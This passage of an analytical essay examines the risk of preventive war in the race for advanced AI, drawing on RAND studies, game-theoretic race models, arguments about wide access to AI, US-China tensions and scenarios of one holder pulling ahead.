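In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared the two motives. They considered the political consequences of continued rapid progress towards AGI, developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding but uses the term "preventive attacks" in the comparison, which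 fits limited strikes better than "preventive war" does.

The framework has four main variables, which Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes from the RAND paper:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects, including its size and speed
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the state thinks a conflict with its rival is inevitable, or expects the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger

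The variables explain why the overall probability is low. Leaders would attack only if they expected a decisive and lasting loss of power to an enemy bent on their destruction. They would also have to think that force would prevent the loss without starting a general war that could destroy them anyway. A leader who doubts any of these things has a reason to wait.

The model of preventive war from the previous section can help show why a monopoly might be the more dangerous situation. Suppose again that a gain in the next period is worth 0.9 times as much as the same gain now. In one case, a laggard faces a leader whose chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.95. In the other, a sole holder of AGI faces a follower whose chance of winning is 0.05 today but will rise to 0.5 once it has AGI too. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Burdette and Demelash.

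| | Laggard attacks the leader | Sole holder attacks a follower |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war to the attacker, before its costs | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Value of the best possible peace | 1.45 | 5.5 |
| Highest cost at which attack still pays | 3.55 | 4.0 |

The two states have almost the same motive. The laggard wants to avoid being dominated, and the sole holder wants to keep its dominance, which matters about as much to it. A loss of 5, the earlier figure for nuclear retaliation, would be enough to deter either of them. The difference in how likely they are to attack must therefore come from how much each expects to lose and how likely it thinks an attack is to succeed. A laggard would be attacking a country at least as strong as itself. A sole holder might expect its AI to find the follower's laboratories, disable them and limit any retaliation. It would also have seen what AGI can do, whereas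 a laggard would have to act on a forecast.

When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, so a monopoly does not make an attack inevitable. But the danger of preventive war continues after one country wins the race, because each country that later comes close to AGI gives the winner a new reason to strike. The world can't go from one holder to several without facing this danger, unless the first holder shares the technology or several countries reach AGI at nearly the same time.

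### What leaders believe about AGI

All of these calculations use leaders' own estimates of the probabilities, which may be far from the true ones. According to the passages Clark quotes, the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can then hope to catch up.

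Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems like an obvious duty, but it could also persuade them that an attack is worth the risk. There is some evidence that such beliefs affect people's advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on RAND exercises in which participants had to recommend an American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so urgent that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants in an exercise face no real retaliation. Still, such haste would leave less time to find out whether the fear was justified.

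*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), is a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Fearon doubts that AGI could ever make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. Yet a government might attack simply because it feared that its rival was close to having that ability. Technical arguments can therefore prevent a war only if the frightened government hears and trusts them.

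Kreps sees the main danger in the period before AGI arrives, when governments would not know their rivals' progress or intentions and could easily misjudge both. Kreps concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow one, because it would shorten this uncertain period and give everyone similar expectations. AGI could then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

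Brundage thinks the problem is speed, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and Brundage already sees AI companies doing this. As AI gets more powerful, the same habit would lead to accidents, misuse or violent conflict rather than just faulty products. Brundage expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which would leave governments little time to put careful rules in place.

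The disagreement is partly about whether a fast race could be transparent. There is good reason to think that competitive pressure makes openness less likely, though the collection's editors leave the question open. In Debs and Monteiro's work on hidden arms programmes, a state that fears a preventive attack has an incentive to build in secret, and the leading AI laboratories already have unreleased models. Kreps's proposal also does not address the commitment problem. Better information would strengthen the motive for attack if it revealed that a rival really was a few months from a decisive lead. Speed would make this worse because the whole shift in power would happen in a single step.

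Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments are anywhere near this point. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so leaders have no experience of it and are likely to treat it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Leaders' disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it may also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

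Disbelief might not last, however. If a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, leaders could change their minds within weeks. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They also think AI makes states more likely to misjudge their relative strength. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure AI capability, so two states could each believe they were stronger. A state might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons.

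### Models of a two-country race

Other researchers have modelled the race as simple games to see when two countries would hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each country choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm of c, which covers disasters such as an AI escaping human control or a conflict between great powers. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, below one half.

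Accelerating against a slow rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the gain is smaller than c, mutual restraint is also stable.

This example uses numbers that are not in the paper. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25, so that accelerating against a slow rival is worth an extra 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

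| Shared harm | Own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | Baseline | 60 | 30 |
| c = 10 | Accelerated | 70 | 50 |
| c = 30 | Baseline | 60 | 10 |
| c = 30 | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

With a harm of 10, each country accelerates and ends up with 50 instead of 60. With a harm of 30, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. But in both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will suffer the harm anyway. So fear of a disaster is not enough to stop the race unless each country can see what the other is doing.

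Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. The countries can then agree to go slowly and threaten to accelerate for good if either cheats. Suppose c is 10, the other numbers are unchanged, and neither country earns anything from AI along the way. This threat then works only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is less than one half. A round is in effect the time one country needs to notice that the other has cheated and respond. As AGI gets closer, the chance that it arrives within that time can rise, so an agreement that has held for years may fail near the end.

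*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a continuous-time model in which each side can deploy AGI now or wait. Verification slows the race while the technology is in development but makes the final "breakout" less stable. The paper also derives a "cancellation effect". If a catastrophe would hurt both sides regardless of who caused it, neither can avoid it by waiting for the other to deploy, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. In a range of conditions that the paper calls the "suicide region", the sides deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens this region because it lowers the expected value of deploying without giving either side a reason to wait.

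These results help explain why states might race, but not whether they would attack. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country cannot strike its rival, and war is only one part of the shared harm. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), does include sabotage. In its model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds growing risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or the spread of AI to others.

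Root's equilibrium resembles MAIM, except that both countries sabotage each other and neither gains the benefits of restraint. The two RAND models also differ in the effect of repetition, which can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' game but worsens the rivalry in Root's. The games can show which assumptions favour conflict, but not how likely an attack on a real data centre is.

The most questionable assumption in the simpler game may be the gap between A and B. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country in second place could benefit from the leader's work, perhaps enough to make second place better than first. If B in the example rose from 20 to 80, accelerating against a slow rival would be worth only 5, and even a harm of 10 would make mutual restraint stable. In late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by months, which suggests second place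 may be worth a lot. Second place would be worth much less if a lead of a few months let the winner shut everyone else out.

### Washington, Beijing and Taiwan

American leaders often describe AI as a race with a winner. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from such statements that the US government is seeking a monopoly on AGI, although the statements do not prove it.

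China's position is less clear. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. The speech does not require that reading, since a country can want to lead the world's AI diplomacy without wanting to be the only one with AGI. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. A publication from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing warns that talk of an "AI race" destroys trust, because neither government can propose cooperation without appearing to make a concession. If so, such talk could help create the beliefs that make an attack more likely.

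At least one American strategist has argued that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to building AGI first, the United States should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres before China finished. Such strikes would aim to prevent a rival's monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash judged the weaker of the two motives. This is an analyst's proposal, not a government's plan, but it shows that the idea is no longer confined to critics who warn against it.

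Such strikes on data centres may be most likely during a war that starts for some other reason. Most attacks on nuclear facilities have happened during wars already under way. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack showed that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets, although Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

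A crisis over Taiwan could combine the two dangers. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as part of its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to turn into a war. Delaney observes that an attack on data centres in the United States would seem much less outlandish once the United States and China were at war. Chinese leaders who would never start a war to stop an American AI project might still strike it during a war already under way, particularly if they thought it could decide who won.

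## Does wide access take away the reason to attack?

A Chinese government that could already run AI as good as America's would have much less reason to bomb American data centres. The case for wide access as a safeguard against preventive war has four steps:

1. States start preventive wars because they fear a large and lasting shift in power.
2. If many states and firms hold transformative AI, no state expects such a shift.
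3. If many projects exist, destroying one of them achieves little.
4. Wide access therefore makes preventive war less attractive.

The second premise is about motive, and the third is about what force can accomplish. Either would support the conclusion without the other, so a critic has to answer both. The first premise limits how much the argument can show, because wars also come from private information and from the cost of permanent deterrence, and wide access might not affect those causes.

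### Who makes the argument

Few writers set out all four steps. The online essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* comes closest. It imagines two countries, a Hegemon and a Challenger, that both want as much relative power as possible and have AGI that obeys them. If AI improves slowly, many AGIs of similar ability will exist at once, and a small lead gives neither country much reason to strike first. But the essay warns that even then, if each country can hide how good its AGI is and break into the other's systems unnoticed, both may misjudge the balance of power, and neither could easily enforce a pact.

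The essay also draws on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that arms races over quality lead to war less often than arms races over quantity. A state with worse technology can hope to make the next breakthrough itself, whereas a state with fewer battleships may expect to stay behind. That hope is reasonable only if the loser of one round is still free to compete in the next.

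*Against racing to AGI* also argues that losing the race is much less frightening if AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner cannot dominate the other nations combined and they may catch up in time.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues for deliberately balancing AI capabilities. *AI 2027* forecasts that one company's AI will race far ahead and, in one version of the ending, kill nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the forecast gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks defence is hopeless only if one actor gets far ahead of the rest, so spreading the technology helps to keep power balanced. He adds that this does not make it good to speed up frontier AI just because the work is open source. In another essay, quoted by Cryptonewz, he proposes to "mandate more diffusion"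 in response to extreme concentrations of power.

Buterin does not think that spreading the technology is enough. *d/acc* (2025) proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as air filters and early warning of pandemics, without putting them under central control. Buterin warns that if attack remains easier than defence, decentralisation leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering to protect everybody and then ruling permanently. This version of the argument adds a premise about defence. Buterin focuses mainly on rogue AI and abusive rulers, and gives little attention to governments that start wars out of fear.

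In August 2026, Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a broader defence of wide access, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, and that people with their own AI systems would keep each other in check. For example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are today. He also rejects the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe.

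Zuckerberg does not, however, want a balance between countries. In the essay, he calls for an American lead and for export controls on chips to slow rival states. He makes no argument about preventive war, but a Chinese official could reasonably see the plan as wide access for Americans and their allies, with China kept behind.

Opponents of an American monopoly do not always favour wide access. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superintelligence would give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security, and that an adversary might attack, believing it could keep the war limited. But the paper recommends slow, cooperative development, and it credits nuclear deterrence with preserving stability among a small number of states.

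### The first holder may fight to stay alone

The second and third premises are about a world in which many actors already hold transformative AI. Before then, the first actor to hold it may fight to keep its monopoly.

In the earlier example of a sole holder, the follower's chance of winning a war was about to rise from 0.05 to 0.5. If d is again 0.9 and war costs the holder 0.3, the two sides of the condition for attack, d × p′ − p > (1 − d) × c, are:

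0.9 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.40

(1 − 0.9) × 0.3 = 0.03

The first holder of transformative AI is much better off attacking than not attacking. A second holder may make later wars less likely, but its arrival means a large and lasting loss of power for the first. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that preserving a monopoly is the stronger motive for war.

The same formula gives very different results for other situations that could arise as AI spreads. In the table below, p and p′ are the strengthening side's chances of winning, and the last column gives the highest cost at which that side's opponent would still gain by attacking. The probabilities are illustrative.

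| Situation | p now | p′ later | d × p′ − p | Attack pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sole holder faces a follower | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Two holders stay nearly equal | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.005 | Never pays |
| A state without AI faces a group of holders | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| One of two holders makes better use of AI | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 1.3 |

People who defend wide access usually have the second row in mind, and the formula supports their view in that case. The second premise fails in the other three rows.

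A follower's best protection against the first holder is the ability to retaliate. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* likens a Hegemon that sees a Challenger nearing AGI to the United States before the first Soviet nuclear test. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a strike on the Soviet Union, but American leaders decided the drawbacks were too great. The essay argues that a Hegemon would have even less reason to strike now, because other countries already have nuclear weapons.

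This is reassuring about China but much less so about countries without a nuclear arsenal. Very weak followers might also be safe, because even transformative AI would do little to make them a threat to a superpower. The followers in most danger are those strong enough to pose a threat but without a secure means of retaliation. Iraq, Syria and Iran were in roughly this position when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear sites.

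The first holder also has options short of war. It could cut off the follower's supply of chips, sabotage its computers or hire away its best researchers. These measures are less dangerous than an invasion, but each would slow or prevent the wide access that the argument relies on.

### What does destroying one project achieve?

The third premise is convincing when the attacker wants to stop the technology altogether. Suppose a sole holder faces five followers and will lose its monopoly if even one develops the technology. If each strike has an 80 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the holder has only about a 33 per cent chance of stopping all five. It would also have to carry out five attacks and might end up at war with several countries at once.

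States usually fear a particular enemy, so the existence of other projects does not by itself remove the reason to attack. If India wanted to stop Pakistan from getting transformative AI, a French project would make attacking Pakistan's project pointless only if Pakistan could quickly replace what it had lost, by copying a French model or renting French computers. A project's protection from attack therefore depends on how easily its owner could recover, and the number of projects in the world is a poor measure of that.

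Software is much easier to recover than hardware. After an open release, a government can keep copies of a model in a hundred places, and a bombing campaign would not destroy them all. Large data centres are expensive, conspicuous and slow to replace. A rival that destroyed a country's few largest sites could take away most of its AI workforce, even if every model survived. Chip production is another weak point that many projects share. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would hurt almost every holder of transformative AI, although those with large stocks of chips would suffer least.

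### Access is not equal power

Two countries that download the same model do not become equally strong. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by how much money and organisational capital they require. The money required depends partly on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry shares the development costs. Organisational capital is his term for an armed force's capacity to change how it trains, promotes and fights.

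Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. A navy has to pay for the ships and aircraft, then spend years learning to operate them together, so few countries have ever had an effective carrier fleet. Knowing how a carrier works was never the main obstacle. Innovations that need a lot of money but little reorganisation tend to favour rich, established powers. When reorganisation is the main difficulty, a newer or more flexible force may overtake an old one attached to its habits.

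An open-weight model is cheap to obtain. But an army that wants to use it for planning, intelligence and thousands of drones still needs chips, secure networks, good data and factories, and its commanders have to trust the system enough to change their plans. Some states will manage this much sooner than others. AI could speed this up by doing some of the work, such as writing software and training staff, but it would probably help the states with the most computing power the most.

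Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, can improve almost every industry, but firms must first redesign their factories and workers must learn new skills, which takes decades. In Ding's account, countries rose more by spreading such technologies widely than by inventing them first, and spreading them depended on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. This is why the United States gained more than Germany from the machinery of the late nineteenth century, even though German science was excellent.

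Slow adoption weakens the second premise of the case for wide access, because access alone will not make countries equal. But it also helps the case by preventing sudden shifts in power, since even the first holder will need years to turn AI into military power. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Ding and Allan Dafoe to show that AI may not quickly bring military dominance. If they are right, preventive war is unlikely whether access is wide or narrow, so wide access would not be the only reason for peace.

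The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea have far less computing power than the United States or China. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, they hope that using AI throughout their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it, which is close to Ding's view. Segal warns that they may never catch up if building models continues to take enormous amounts of power and money, and if advanced AI speeds up its own development.

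Rented access is even less reassuring to a government that fears a rival that owns its systems. Segal notes that AI companies could cut off weaker states even over a dispute about taxes or online content rules.

### The states left outside

Several allies can share a monopoly on transformative AI. If the United States, Japan and the European Union all held it and kept it from China, Chinese leaders would face a united group with a technology China lacked. Giving the technology to another American ally would not calm them and might frighten them more.

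The table suggests that an excluded state would often have less to gain from war than a sole holder. In its third row, the group of holders already wins with probability 0.8, so the outsider has little to lose by waiting. An attack is worthwhile only if the attacker's expected losses from it are below 0.55. Losses from a raid or sabotage might be that low, but losses from a war against a group of AI-armed states would not be. An excluded state with a strong army and a nuclear arsenal, such as Russia, would have more to lose and might be more dangerous.

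Excluded states could also try to protect themselves in ways that make others less safe. Rendall and colleagues think handing nuclear launch decisions to machines might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state might do this without wanting a war, only to make sure it could respond before an opponent with better AI destroyed its weapons.

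### Rivals that share the same technology

A technology that everyone has can still change the balance between two neighbours. Railways were available to every country in Europe before 1914, but German war plans relied on Russia needing much longer than Germany to bring its army to the front. New Russian lines, built partly with French loans, threatened to remove that advantage within a few years, so wide access to railways would not have reassured the German general staff.

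Transformative AI could have similar effects. Suppose two hostile countries of equal strength download the same model, but one has far more factories that can make drones. If that country's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.7, its neighbour gains by attacking as long as its own losses from the war are below 1.3. That is much lower than the limit of 4.0 for a sole holder, but a government that expected a short war might think its losses would stay below 1.3.

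More holders also means more pairs in which such a shift could happen. Three holders form three pairs, and ten form 45. Most of these pairs would have no quarrel, and many would have an ocean between them. But wide access could reduce the risk of a very large war over global dominance and still increase the number of regional rivalries in which one side fears it is falling behind.

Better defences would do more than wider access to weaken the reason to attack. If AI made it much easier to hold territory than to take it, a neighbour's growing strength would be less threatening, which is why Buterin insists on defensive technology. If AI helped attackers more than defenders, giving it to everyone would give every state more reason to fear its neighbours.

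### Four routes to wide access

Transformative AI could reach many actors through open release, theft, parallel development or negotiated sharing. Actors have the strongest reason to attack when they foresee a sudden rise in a rival's power, but if the rise is over before they can react, an attack can no longer prevent it.

| Route | How sudden | How visible | Main danger on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
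| Open release | Copies spread within days | Everyone sees the release | The home government blocks it to keep the lead |
| Theft | As soon as the thief can run the model | Hidden, perhaps for months | The victim attacks on suspicion |
| Parallel development | Usually months or years | Data centres visible, abilities less so | The leader has time to attack |
| Negotiated sharing | As fast as the parties agree | Open to the parties | The first holder delays or backs out |

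Open release leaves the least time for a preventive attack, because once a model's weights are public, destroying a rival's laboratories would not restore the first holder's monopoly. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta said in August 2026 that it was opening the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and would soon do the same for a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could do this because the models did not seem valuable enough as weapons for the US government to forbid it. The government would have more reason to forbid the release of a model that promised military dominance. Even Zuckerberg would give the government early access to new models and "potentially some period of advantage" in using advanced systems, during which the United States would be the only holder.

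Theft is also quick, but the victim may not know it has happened. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies reach only the second or third level, while keeping out the most capable states requires the fifth. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, without stealing any files. For these reasons, some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Zuckerberg similarly argued in an earlier letter on open models, reported by TIME, that closing American models "will not work" as a way to keep them from China.

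Secrecy can protect a country that steals the technology from being attacked. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first nuclear bomb, which it tested in August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought 1953 was the most likely date, and the United States could hardly have timed a last-minute attack to stop a test it did not expect for years. But a government that suspects a theft may attack too early, or attack a country that has stolen nothing, as can happen in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arms programmes.

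Parallel development gives the leader the most warning, but it also makes each step smaller. If the follower's chance of winning rose from 0.05 to 0.5 in nine equal steps, attacking would never be worthwhile at a war cost of 0.4 or more. If the same rise happened suddenly, the cost would have to be at least 4.0. At a cost of 0.3, attacking would still be worthwhile during the first two of the nine steps. A slow follower is therefore safest if it can make the cost of war high before it starts to catch up.

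Negotiated sharing avoids a fight with the first holder because the first holder has agreed to it. But the first holder could break a promise to share later, so others may not believe it. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union once they were ready. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even share its milking machines. A more credible deal would have to transfer something valuable at the start, such as chips or a working model, while the first holder was still ahead.

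*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that coordination on AI becomes harder as development spreads to more places, because an agreement has to satisfy more actors. Governments that want negotiated access may therefore find it easier to agree while there are only two or three serious developers.

### When the claim holds

Wide access does most to prevent war when the states that most fear each other get transformative AI at about the same time, or when the first to get it cannot safely attack the others. These states must also be able to turn it into military and economic strength at a similar pace. If China had American models but only a tenth of America's computing power, it might still expect to fall behind, which would give it a reason to attack.

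Holders don't need to be exactly equal. Patell and Guest suggest that it may be enough to make adversaries more confident that the leader would not trample them. A secure nuclear arsenal or a model a few months behind the best could give a second-place state much of that confidence.

Researchers disagree about how small the gap must be. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, fears that defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose, and would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months seems tolerable because building physical infrastructure takes years. They were debating defence against a rogue AI, but a government that fears a rival state faces the same question. If Kokotajlo is right, even the four-month average lag of open models in 2026 would leave little margin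 for error.

Governments also need a way to verify that the gap is small. If they suspect that others secretly have much better systems, the spread of public models will not reassure them. Inspections or shared tests could help if the gap really is small.

Almost all of the reduction in the incentive to attack comes from the first few additional holders. If the United States and China both have transformative AI, neither has to fight to prevent the other's monopoly, and access for a third or fourth great power may remove a similar fear elsewhere. Access for a fortieth state or the general public adds very little, because they were never likely to start a war over who got the technology first.

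## Could one holder still pull ahead and dominate the rest?

Holders that are equal today may still have a reason to fight if one of them seems about to pull far ahead. A balance between the United States and China, for example, would not reassure either government for long if it expected the other to take a large lead the following year.

In the extreme case, one holder gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as enough to achieve "complete world domination". This requires much more than having the best technology or the largest economy. A holder might achieve it by growing so fast that no other economy mattered, or by escaping the threat of nuclear retaliation, which now protects even poor nuclear powers from conquest.

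### How a small lead can widen

AI can speed up its own development by writing better training software, designing better chips and helping to run the factories that make them. Each improvement yields AI that is better at producing the next one. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback may already be visible, because by 2026 AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

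The faster progress is, the further behind in capability a given delay leaves a follower. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability L months after the leader, and capability doubles every T months. The leader's capability is then always 2^(L/T) times the follower's.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a four-month lag | Ratio with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 |
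| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 |

In 2026, open-weight models trailed the leading models by four months on average. If progress sped up a great deal, the same lag could put the leader much further ahead of everyone else in capability.

The table assumes the lag stays the same. This is plausible for a follower that catches up by copying, since stealing or imitating a model takes some time however fast the leader moves. A follower that relies on its own research and has fewer chips could fall further behind each month. If the leader's capability doubled every three months and the follower's every four, the ratio between them would double every year.

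Capability here means the useful work AI can do per chip, so having more chips multiplies a holder's lead in capability. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If its AI also did four times as much work per chip, the United States would have about 28 times as much AI labour. Its advantage in overall strength would be smaller, because extra researchers eventually run out of useful experiments and armies also need steel and fuel.

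### Could one country outgrow the world?

A country could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy outgrew all the others combined. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this possibility in a tentative essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Under ordinary growth, two economies that expand at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this, because a country could use its output to build more chips and robots, which are in effect more workers, and these would produce more output still. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger. In Forethought's equation, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has grown after t years to:

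Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

The constant k sets the strength of the feedback. The numbers in the following example are not from the essay. The leader starts 10 per cent ahead and k is 0.001, so the two economies initially grow by about 11 and 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 244 | 200 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 917 | 500 | 1.8 |
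| 9 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

The follower always reaches each size about eleven months after the leader. The ratio of their outputs soars because by year nine the leader's output is doubling in less than three weeks. Shortly afterwards the formula gives an infinite output, which is impossible, so physical limits must slow growth at some point. If those limits capped both economies' growth at one doubling a year, the leader would end up less than twice as large as the follower.

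The top speed of growth is therefore the most important unknown. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview about a possible industrial explosion, reports an estimate that an economy able to replicate itself without human labour would double roughly every year, and does not treat raw materials as a hard barrier. The 2025 essay describes doubling times of weeks as plausible at the limit of technology, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. In a RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to ordinary growth of 2 per cent, this would double output in about twelve years, and an eleven-month lead would mean only about 5 per cent more output.

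### Trade, shared suppliers and copying

The equation assumes that each country relies entirely on its own resources. When countries trade, each one's growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull ahead of the rest.

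The United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70 per cent. (The multiple has to apply to the ratio of American to foreign output, since eight times a quarter is more than 100 per cent.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

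Dependence on foreign suppliers could also hold a leader back. Many countries contribute to the production of advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make them alone. Forethought doubts that this would be enough to stop a determined leader. If a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with most of world output would still have most of it, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms. But this reasoning assumes that a break would hurt every country equally. A leader whose AI needed foreign chip-making machines might lose far more than its trading partners.

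Forethought takes copying more seriously. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technologies others had already invented. The same happens in AI. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question. Forethought thinks even that graph made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, and anyone who buys a new robot can take it apart.

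Companies in the leading country would probably help spread the technology. American AI could design a better robot, but most of the world's factories and industrial workers are in other countries. An American company could make a lot of money by having its AI instruct workers in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales by its own companies and accept slower growth for a while. Forethought thinks a single country is unlikely to do this unless a small group seizes power there. The United States and its allies are more likely to extend their chip export controls and outgrow the authoritarian countries together.

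A victorious bloc might not stay united. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. A shared ideology or an enforceable promise could hold the bloc together, but the risk of a later split gives its members some reason to help the outsiders stay competitive.

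The slow adoption that Horowitz and Ding describe would hold back a leader too. A software lead of a few months might end before the leader had produced many weapons. Fearon adds, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI cannot settle whose interests should prevail when people want different things.

### Will followers have time to defend themselves?

A leader that cannot outgrow its rivals might still be able to disable them before they catch up. Some philosophers call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the polarity problem. A simple model of this problem, in which the actors are AI systems rather than states, compares three lengths of time: the leader's time to prepare an attack, the follower's time to prepare a defence, and the lag between them. The leader can end up alone if:

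attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare and a defence takes 30. A follower that is 20 days behind the leader will have its defence ready on day 50, and both will survive. A follower that is 120 days behind will be ready on day 150, which is 90 days too late. To survive, the follower's lag must be shorter than the difference between the two preparation times, which here is 30 days.

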